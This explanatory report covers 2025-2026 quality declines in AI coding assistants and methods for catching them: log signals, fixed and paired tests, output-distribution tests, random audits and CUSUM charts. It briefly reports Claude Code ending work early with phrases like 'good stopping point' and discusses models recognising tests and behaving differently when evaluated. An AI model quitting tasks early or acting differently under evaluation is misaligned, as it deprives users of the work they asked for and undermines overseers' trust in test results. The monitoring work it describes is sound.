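On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

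Anthropic explained this change in a dialog box inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, yet most users stayed on medium. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the name bcherny, one user replied that they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived" and they had lost perhaps a day of work. Evidently, users may not connect a decline in quality with a change even when it has been announced.

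On 26 March, a bug in Claude Code began deleting the model's record of its own reasoning, which the program normally keeps so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier changes. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model kept working with less and less record of why it was doing the work, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

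The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were running a different version from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce even in the public version, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Some people regularly use sessions that have been left idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in sessions like these than in recent ones. A fault can therefore be rare across all sessions and still affect some heavy users most of the time.

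When Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This is the clearest case in which an evaluation identified the cause, but engineers ran it only because users had complained.

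Estimates of how far quality fell vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure concerns one instruction on one evaluation, so the two don't contradict each other. But Nolan doesn't describe the tasks or the period behind the 47% figure, which makes it hard to assess. Nolan also reports that another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52% of coding tasks for Opus 4.7 and 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those results compare two models and barely differ, so they don't show that either model declined.

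Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Some of those users had struggled to be believed. According to Nolan, Anthropic implied in its early messages that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, although the company denies that it lacked transparency.

### What one developer's logs showed

The most detailed evidence from outside the company came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who posted an analysis of Claude Code logs on GitHub. The developer benvanik (2026) also published the text, and explains in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude wrote it from his own logs. The logs cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool uses between 30 January and 1 April 2026.

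The main finding was that Claude Code had begun changing files without reading much first. It made 6.6 file reads per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Between those periods, the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the developer's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

The analysis linked this decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. The share of reasoning missing from the logs passed 50% on 8 March, the day of an independent complaint about quality. The analysis also used another field in the logs to estimate that the typical length of reasoning had already fallen by 67% by late February.

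Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that affected what users saw but not how the model reasoned. He explained that transcripts on a user's computer would no longer contain the reasoning, which could mislead anyone analysing them. He suggested two other causes for the shorter reasoning. From 9 February, the model had by default decided how long to think, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium. The user who had done the analysis answered that he had turned both off, and that the reasoning was still shallow at maximum effort.

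Anthropic's later report doesn't settle the dispute. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats the symptoms in the logs as closely matching the three faults Anthropic found, but the dates don't fit well. The bug that deleted reasoning began on 26 March, three days after the period with 2.0 reads per edit ended, and the brevity instruction came three weeks later. The lower default effort started on 4 March, but it shouldn't have affected someone who had set maximum effort. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. The early February change that let the model decide how long to think fits the timing better, if the developer hadn't yet turned it off.

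A change in how the developer worked could also explain much of the fall. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of prompts he typed hardly changed. About a quarter of the March requests came from agents that other agents had started. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, the log may record an edit without a read.

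The baseline is also weak. The analysis counted 72 edits without a prior read in the early period. If those were 6.2% of the total, that period had only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period. The ratio also didn't hold steady at 6.6. It was 21.8 in the last days of January, 6.3 the following week and 5.2 the week after that.

The most striking number in the analysis is also the easiest to explain without a decline in Claude's work. The developer wrote a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", with which Claude tried to end work early. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after Claude had used it, so the script may not have existed before then.

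Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. One person's working habits are therefore less likely to explain the whole decline. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code was behaving differently on her work by March, but they don't show how much of the difference came from Anthropic.

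### Similar faults at OpenAI

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation into users' complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. Complaints rose around the launch of a new Codex model in September 2025, but neither the staff's own use of Codex nor the main product statistics had shown a problem.

Tibo's team found several small problems and no single large cause. A bug made answers switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could go wrong if interrupted halfway.

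Part of the problem came from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary. Tests confirmed that the model performs worse as these summaries accumulate within a session, and a growing share of sessions used them. People were also connecting more outside tools, although OpenAI recommended simple setups for the best results.

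Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tibo, the Codex product lead, announced repairs after complaints about OpenAI's Astra model. An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the model stop early or answer old messages, and affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured servers had measurably lowered quality for the requests they handled. Some "skills", reusable instructions that people had written for earlier models, activated too often with Astra or kept it from checking its own work. An office that has tuned its instructions for one model could have the same problem when the provider replaces that model.

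Brief faults happen too. Anthropic acknowledged, in a notice reproduced in *Incident History*, that some structured outputs, which follow a fixed format so that other software can read them, had been worse for about ten hours on 22 and 23 April 2026.

Many other reports contain too little to establish a decline. The user who posted *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* on OpenAI's forum admitted having no solid evidence. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an early notice from 27 October, gives no cause, and "degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed replies rather than worse ones. In *Cursor behavior changed*, a thread on the coding tool's forum, staff told jean-luc that the automatic setting had moved many of the user's requests to a new, larger model. That probably explains the change in behavior, but a larger model isn't necessarily worse.

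### What usage logs can reveal without anyone judging the outputs

Most AI products already record what users and assistants do, so a change in those records could reveal a decline in quality before anyone checks an output for accuracy. The table lists four such signals and some other reasons they might change.

| Signal | What it may show | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | Users ask again because the first answer was poor | Harder tasks, slow replies, or curiosity about alternatives |
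| Reversions | Users undo the assistant's work | A change of plan, or an easier way to undo |
| Reading before editing | The assistant prepares less before it acts | Simpler tasks, better search tools, or files it has already read |
| Abandoned tasks | Users give up on the assistant | Users who already have what they need |

Retries, reversions and abandoned tasks, like complaints, depend on users noticing that something is wrong. Users can even give a worse assistant higher satisfaction ratings, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI's assistant became excessively flattering.

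How much the assistant reads before editing is a more useful measure here because it tracks what the assistant does, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The office could log which pages of each contract the assistant opens before it writes a summary. The log would reveal skipped work, such as reading only thirty pages of a ninety-page contract or leaving out the annexes, but not misunderstandings, such as copying the wrong date after opening every page.

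Reads per edit can also fall because the tasks change, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose an assistant makes eight reads per edit in unfamiliar code and one in routine changes. If 80% of edits are in unfamiliar code, the average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6. If that share falls to 14%, the average is about 2.0. A change in tasks could therefore explain the entire fall in the AMD logs, but it would have to be very large.

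OpenAI dealt with this problem better by comparing groups of users over the same period. Tibo's team modelled how hour-to-hour retention of Codex users varied with the model, software version, time of day, hardware and other features of their requests. Users don't choose which hardware handles their requests, so the people on old and new machines were probably doing similar work. The team then tested each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some of the older machines. The retention data gave some support to that result.

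An office could use the same idea by sending a random tenth of its contracts to a second assistant from another provider. If both assistants start opening fewer pages, the contracts have probably changed. If only one does, it's more likely that the assistant or the software around it has changed.

Comparing quality over time also requires records from before the decline. The person who wrote the AMD analysis warned in his reply to bcherny that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, so most users who suspected a decline could compare current output only with their memories. Most of his own January logs were missing.

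### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model that makes fewer reads per edit has changed its behaviour but has not necessarily got worse, because a better model might need fewer reads. Researchers argued over the same distinction in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

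Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On that evidence, GPT-4 had switched from one habitual guess to another and had never been good at the task. The code result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, and the comparison hadn't tested whether the code itself was correct.

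This criticism doesn't fully explain the prime-number result. In a revised version of the study that included both prime and composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only about 50% in March.

Changed behaviour can also do as much damage as lost ability. A program that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have failed in June even if the code itself was good. In the contract office, an assistant that can read annexes but no longer opens them leaves out the same clauses as one that can't read them. The distinction matters mainly when choosing a remedy, because a new instruction may restore a behaviour but not a lost ability.

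### Sudden changes that looked gradual

Most of the faults at Anthropic began on a particular day, yet users described a slow, uneven decline. The three faults of spring 2026 show how this happened. The lower default effort and the bug that deleted reasoning overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and between 4 March and 20 April at least one fault was active except during the six days from 10 to 16 April. Each fault also affected different people. Someone who had set high effort and never left a session idle would have been affected only by the brevity instruction, while someone who kept the default and often returned to old sessions would have had trouble for more than five weeks.

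When averaged over all users, these steps look like a gradual decline. Anthropic found the same pattern in 2025, when different symptoms on different platforms looked like random, inconsistent degradation. An investigator who expects one cause will find that no single update explains all the complaints, and may conclude that users are imagining the decline.

The cases below come from Anthropic, Anthropic's 2026 report, Tibo and Sina, and include only faults that somebody found. Many of these faults affected programmers, who can test code by running it, so delays are probably longer than the table shows for less visible faults, such as clauses missing from contract summaries. Days to fix are counted from the start of the fault to the first fix for the model or product named.

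| Fault | Share affected | Days to fix | What missed it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, Claude, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 | Noisy evaluations | Growing complaints from users |
| Stray characters, Claude, 2025 | Not published | 3 for Opus 4 and 4.1, 8 for Sonnet 4 | Checks before deployment | Investigation after complaints |
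| Token-selection bug, Claude, 2025 | Not published | About 10 for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Evaluations | Investigation, then complaints about Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort, Claude Code, 2026 | Users who kept the default, which most did | 34 | Tests that showed only a slight loss | Complaints from users |
| Deleted reasoning, Claude Code, 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour idle | 15 | Code reviews, tests and staff use | Complaints from users |
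| Brevity instruction, Claude Code, 2026 | Not published | 4 | Weeks of narrower tests | Broader evaluation after complaints |
| Language switching, Codex, 2025 | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | Staff use and product statistics | Complaints from users |
| Conversation experiment, Astra, 2026 | About 4,000 to 5,000 users | Not published | Not published | Work with users who had complained |

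## Repeating fixed tests on the live system

Users' complaints revealed most of the faults described above. An office whose staff no longer check the assistant's everyday work can't rely on complaints, but it can give the assistant the same tasks every week and count how many it gets right.

The contract office can build its test set from the months when staff checked every summary. They corrected the bad ones, so the office has a reliable summary of each contract from that time. It can choose several hundred of these contracts and list a few facts that each summary must contain, such as the notice period and the cap on liability, so that a program can score the summaries. It then runs the assistant on the set several times to record a baseline and to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. After that, it repeats the test every week with the same instructions and compares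 each contract's results with its baseline.

The scoring program also has to stay the same, because a change in it can look like a change in the assistant. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how the research group runs a well-known set of programming tasks, lists revisions of the test software with dates and version numbers.

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) describe about 105 short tasks that they run every day on models from seven companies for less than $50. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, their results suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days. On 29 July, OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The timing supports a real decline, but each task is worth almost a percentage point, so a few unlucky answers can noticeably move the score. In the two weeks of August that they analysed, the top three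 models often swapped places.

### Testing the route that users take

The test tasks have to pass through the same product and settings as real requests. When three faults in Claude Code lowered quality in spring 2026, Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a test that sent tasks straight to the model would have shown no decline. One of the faults deleted the model's reasoning, but only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so even a test inside Claude Code would have missed it if every task had started in a new session. The contract office's test should therefore match how its staff use the assistant as well as their settings. If they upload scanned contracts with annexes and ask follow-up questions after lunch, the test should do the same.

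One public tracker of coding quality follows part of this advice. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs 50 programming tasks a day directly in Claude Code, without a custom harness.

Sending the same tasks through the product and to the same model through the API can also narrow down the cause of a decline. If scores fall only in the product, the fault is probably in the harness. If they fall in both, the model or the serving system is more likely to have changed. A change in the office's own contracts can't explain either result, because the test contracts stay the same.

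### How many tasks it takes to see a small fall

Suppose an assistant gets 70% of the test tasks right, and the office wants an 80% chance of noticing if that falls to 67%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which looks for improvement as well as decline. If each run uses different tasks, the number of tasks per run is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

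With *p*₀ at 0.70 and *p*₁ at 0.67, that is about 3,760 tasks. The number is large partly because chance affects both runs. One run may happen to include more hard tasks, which could easily produce a difference of three percentage points.

Using the same tasks in both runs removes this source of noise. What matters then is how often a task's result changes between runs. If *f* is the share of tasks with different results and *d* is the fall in accuracy, the office needs:

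*n* = ((1.96 × √*f* + 0.842 × √(*f* − *d*²)) / *d*)²

If 10% of results differ between runs, detecting a three-point fall in accuracy takes about 870 tasks, less than a quarter as many. A simpler formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives 864.

On average, about 57 of the 870 tasks would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The other 783 would have the same result both times, so they are no evidence of whether the assistant got worse. If it hadn't changed, each of the 87 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 200 comparisons. This method is called McNemar's test.

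The saving depends on how much results vary between runs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an open model twice on 25,282 tasks without changing anything, and 1.3% of the results differed. Different hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of results without a significant loss of accuracy. In these tests, the model always chose the most probable token. In another experiment that allowed more randomness, about 20% of results changed between runs. At that level, the office would need about 1,740 tasks to detect the same fall. Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of tasks needed by a factor of 2.15 when comparing different models on a public leaderboard.

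With enough tasks, the paired test can detect very small declines. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 percentage points on about 20,000 tasks after changing how a larger model stored its intermediate calculations. They also suggest dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change. In one set of 12,032 questions, 5,604 had the same result in ten slightly randomised runs. Removing those questions nearly halved the set but kept more than 85% of the changed results in two later tests. This is a good way to save money when looking for small numerical changes. But a broken document converter could make the assistant fail questions it had always got right, so the contract office should keep some easy contracts.

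Small daily tests detect only large falls. With 50 tasks, a change on the Marginlab tracker must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points with 350 tasks, about a week's worth, and 2.3 points with 1,400. A real fall exactly as large as the threshold would be detected only about half the time, so reliable detection requires a larger fall.

### Comparing outputs without knowing the right answers

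Writing test tasks with reliable answers takes work, and some jobs have no single right answer. An alternative is to check whether the assistant still produces the same range of outputs as before. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this as a general test for rented models.

Their test collects several answers to each prompt from the old and new versions, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It combines three averages:

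distance = match among old answers + match among new answers − 2 × match between old and new

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the test shuffles the old and new answers together many times and recalculates the distance each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text), with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced different outputs from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

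Later methods use far fewer words. Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the letter "x" and asked for one token back. They averaged each possible token's log probability over ten old replies and separately over ten new ones. Their statistic is the average size of the difference between the old and new averages across tokens.

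That was enough to detect a single step of extra training in some models. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) needed only the text of the replies in a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They looked for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens, so repeated requests give different replies even at the least random setting. A tiny change in the model makes one reply start to dominate.

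| Test | What it compares | Replies per comparison | Detection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Tokens throughout longer answers | 250 old, 250 new | Median power of 77.4% |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log probabilities of the first token | 10 old, 10 new | AUC of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | First token on nearly tied prompts | 250 old, 15 new | AUC of 0.9 |

AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC isn't comparable with power. In the 2025 study, model equality testing had an AUC of only 0.670, but many of the changes were deliberately tiny. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $146 with that test, $0.14 with log probabilities, and $2.20 with tied prompts.

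Both methods found changes in commercial services. The 2025 study monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The 2026 study found lasting changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. The provider's changelog confirmed one of these changes.

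All of these tests are less reliable when only some requests go to a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an original Llama model with answers from a quantized copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing detected the change about as often as it raises false alarms. A test like this would probably have missed Anthropic's 2025 routing error, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

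*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries in such cases:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *q*)

Here *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing it. For a very small model quantized to four bits, *q* was 0.42 with the best prompt. If *δ* is 0.05, detecting a substitute that handled 10% of requests would take about 72 queries, and detecting one that handled 0.8%, the share that Anthropic first misrouted, would take about 890. The real numbers would be higher, because about 5% of genuine answers also look suspicious. With a less suitable prompt, *q* fell to 0.06, barely above that false-alarm rate.

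Tests can miss some changes to a model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a newer test detected hidden instructions better than model equality testing did, but none of the methods compared reliably detected 8-bit versions of two models.

### A changed output may be just as good

These tests detect differences, which can be harmless or even improvements. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate correlation (R² of 0.392). Kübler and colleagues rounded the same model's numbers to eight bits in two ways. One method changed 8.7% of results with no measurable loss of accuracy, while the other changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A rule that raised an alarm whenever more than 5% of results changed would have flagged both.

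An unchanged first token doesn't guarantee unchanged quality either. A provider could make the model stop earlier without affecting how its answers begin, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study. They recommend using their test as a cheap first alarm that leads to a fuller investigation. For the contract office, that would mean running the test every hour and the contracts with known answers whenever it detects a change. The office should still run those contracts every week, since a one-letter prompt won't reveal a fault in the program that reads scanned pages.

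### How a fixed test can miss a decline

Scores on a test of mostly easy tasks change little when the assistant gets worse. If the contract office tests an ordinary mix of contracts, it needs about 1,140 per run, without pairing, to detect a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96%. If it tests only unusual contracts and errors there double from 11% to 22%, it needs about 175. The harder set doesn't measure the overall error rate, but it detects a decline much sooner. Test sets also become easier as models improve. The Center for AI Safety switched to a harder set of programming tasks because the best models were approaching the maximum score on the previous one (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

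Good test scores can also fail to reflect what users need. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that had passed an automatic test. An overall score can also hide a problem in one kind of work. In *Test Before You Deploy*, database and login functions stayed stable across model versions, while tasks that required structured data changed much more. According to Kübler and colleagues, pooling all the tasks is the best way to find a decline that affects everything, but looking at the largest fall in any one category works better when only one category has a problem. They adjust this second test for the number of categories, since one of them will often look bad by chance.

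The office's work will also become less like the test over time. A new client with unusual contracts could double the errors on real work without affecting the score on last year's contracts. The office can add new contracts to the test, with a separate baseline for them, but it can only find out how good its current work is by checking that work.

An assistant can also score well because it has access to the answers. Public test questions may end up in a model's training data, and an assistant with tools can sometimes find the solutions. Epoch AI blocks network access during its coding test and deletes the later project history, which contains the human solution. In the contract office, the corrected summaries might be in the document library the assistant searches. It could then copy a correct notice period even if it had become worse at reading contracts.

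Keeping the test answers away from the assistant conflicts with testing it under the conditions users have. A separate account with an empty memory prevents the assistant from looking up old corrections, but it also won't accumulate the outdated client notes that may be making the assistant worse for everyone else. Before each run, the office could make a fresh copy of a real account and remove only the test answers.

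Finally, models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading models were much better than chance at telling records of tests from records of real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of this recognition appeared in about 26% of the problems in one coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely remarked visibly on being tested, and treats those remarks as a lower bound on how often they recognised a test.

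It is uncertain how much awareness of being tested affects the quality of a model's answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which suppressing this awareness made a Claude model behave worse in some cases. But the studies cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) report effects that differ in size and direction, and one found at most small effects on the answers of open models. If a model recognises the test equally often in every run, the comparison over time can still be sound. But if an update makes the model better at recognising tests and worse at ordinary work, the score might stay level. Real contracts sent in the usual format among other requests should be harder to recognise as tests than a public benchmark. They also make it harder for a dishonest provider to route test questions to a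 better model, a trick that Cai and colleagues describe.

### What freezing a model version protects

If the provider keeps its promise, the weights of a dated model version will not change without warning. Using a dated version also lets the office decide when to switch. Before switching, the office can run the same contracts on the old and new versions in the same week, which is the most useful way to apply the paired comparison.

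The serving system can change even when the model version is fixed. Faults at Anthropic in 2025 lowered quality without a change of model name, and Facchini found different patterns of bias a year apart in a dated version of GPT-4.1. The 2025 monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in 19 OpenAI services, but it ended before most of the year that Facchini's comparison spans. A host can also serve a different model under the same version number. The change that a changelog confirmed in the 2026 study was at the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different and larger model.

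Stronger guarantees require more from the provider or the office. Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a protected area of the processor that can prove to the customer which software and weights it used. In their test with many simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%, but providers would have to adopt it. The office could instead run an open model on its own machines and freeze the serving software too, but it would have to maintain the system itself and might have to use a weaker model.

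The office also has to freeze its own part of the harness, such as the program that reads scanned pages. But it can't freeze everything, because a library of standard clauses has to change when the law does, and clients will keep sending new kinds of contract.

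## Auditing a random sample and charting the results

A fixed test measures how the assistant handles old contracts. To find out how good this week's summaries are, the contract office has to check a random sample of them against their contracts. If it checks only summaries that look suspicious, it will learn little about the rest.

Radiologists face the same problem with software that clears normal chest X-rays on its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals lose their usual audits once radiologists stop reporting these images, and that people report too few incidents with medical devices to replace those audits. It suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal.

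### From selection to verdict

Each week, the office's software could draw 50 of the 1,000 summaries at random, including summaries that nobody opened. It should draw them after the assistant has finished, so that nothing in a request can reveal that someone will check the result. Auditors must not replace a long or hard-to-find contract with an easier one, because errors are most likely in difficult contracts.

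Someone other than the user should then establish ground truth, because the user may already have acted on the summary and so have a reason to hope it is right. The auditor should read the contract first, write down the notice period, the liability cap and the other key terms, and only then open the summary. That makes a missing clause as easy to notice as a wrong date. At half an hour per contract, 50 audits a week take 25 hours.

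The auditor records every verdict, including those on correct summaries, along with the date, the type of contract, the kind of error and the model version. The office also needs to decide in advance what counts as one error. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, shows why. One scribe produced two notes per consultation and the others one, so only error rates per note were comparable. The audit also re-reviewed suspected errors under four standards and had to estimate how many distinct errors its 618 findings represented.

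Some contracts deserve more than their share of audits because mistakes in them cost more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 weekly contracts are high-value, and the office audits 25 of these and 25 of the other 900. After eight weeks, auditors have found 12 errors in 200 high-value summaries (6%) and 4 in 200 others (2%). Adding these up gives 16 errors in 400 audits, or 4%, which is too high because high-value contracts make up half the sample but only a tenth of the work. Weighting each rate by its real share of the work corrects this:

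0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%

The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points instead of the 0.8 that 400 purely random audits would give. In return, the office checks 200 high-value contracts instead of about 40.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

One week's 50 audits contain about one error at the old rate of 2% and two at the new rate of 4%, so a single week's results barely distinguish the two rates. A CUSUM chart adds up the evidence from successive checks. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect declining performance in medical AI, describes it as effective for subtle, gradual changes.

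The chart keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each audit changes the total according to how much more likely its result would be at a 4% error rate than at 2%:

- An error adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693.
- A correct summary subtracts ln(0.98/0.96) = 0.021.
- If the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero.
- If the total reaches 3, the chart raises an alarm.

About 34 correct summaries cancel out one error. Five errors within 27 audits are enough to trigger an alarm, as are eight within 131. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would build up a negative total that later errors would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

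At an error rate of 2%, the total falls by an average of 0.0063 per audit, apart from the floor. At 4%, it rises by an average of 0.0079. For an alarm threshold *h*, the standard approximations are:

average checks to detect the rise = (*h* + e^(−*h*) − 1) / 0.0079

average checks between false alarms = (e^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.0063

In these two formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate. With *h* at 3, the chart detects the rise after about 260 checks and raises a false alarm about once every 2,500 checks. The true numbers are somewhat higher because an error usually takes the total past 3 rather than exactly to it. The table shows the results for 50 audits a week.

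| Alarm threshold | Checks to detect the rise | Weeks | Checks between false alarms | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 3 | 690 | 14 weeks |
| 3 | 260 | 5 | 2,500 | 1 year |
| 4 | 380 | 8 | 7,800 | 3 years |

A threshold of 3 seems sensible for the office. The assistant would make about 100 extra errors before the alarm, which would take five weeks on average, and the office would investigate a false alarm once a year. If one missed error could ruin a client, the office should accept more false alarms or do more audits.

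*KAISEN* (2026) found the same trade-off when it tested CUSUM on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with a shift added at a known time. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 over 48 runs, but the chart then detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41, and the average delay before detection roughly doubled.

The five-week figure assumes the error rate doubles all at once. The chart's total tends to rise only when the error rate is above about 2.9%. If the rate climbs by a tenth of a percentage point a week, it takes nine weeks to reach that level, and the alarm will usually come some weeks later. An update that raises the rate to 2.5% would probably go unnoticed for a long time, but a second one that raises it to 3% would start pushing the total up.

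A simpler option is a Shewhart chart, which evaluates each week separately. It typically raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). With 50 audits a week and a baseline error rate of 2%, four or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. At that error rate, this happens by chance about once in 56 weeks, so false alarms are about as rare as with the CUSUM. But if the error rate rises to 4%, a week has only a 14% chance of containing four or more errors, so detection takes about seven weeks on average, compared with five for the CUSUM.

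The simple weekly chart detects large changes just as well. If the error rate jumped to 10%, both charts would usually raise an alarm within two weeks. An office that wants a chart managers can read at a glance loses fairly little by using the weekly one, provided it does enough audits.

### Why the baseline should stay fixed

Both charts compare new results with a baseline, and many dashboards use a rolling one, such as the average of the previous eight weeks. A rolling baseline adapts to slow drift as well as to harmless changes. If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, the gap between each week's rate and the average of the eight weeks before it stays at 0.45 points, even after the rate has doubled. With a baseline fixed at 2%, the gap reaches two points after twenty weeks.

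A fixed baseline has to be accurate. If the office sets it at 2% when the true rate was always 2.5%, the chart will raise false alarms more than twice as often. The office has thousands of results to estimate the baseline from, because its staff once checked every summary, but those checks may have been less careful than the audits. If staff caught 80% of errors, they would have recorded a true rate of 2% as 1.6%, and more careful auditors would appear to find a decline even if quality hadn't changed. Auditors should therefore recheck a random sample of summaries from the early months and set the baseline from their own results.

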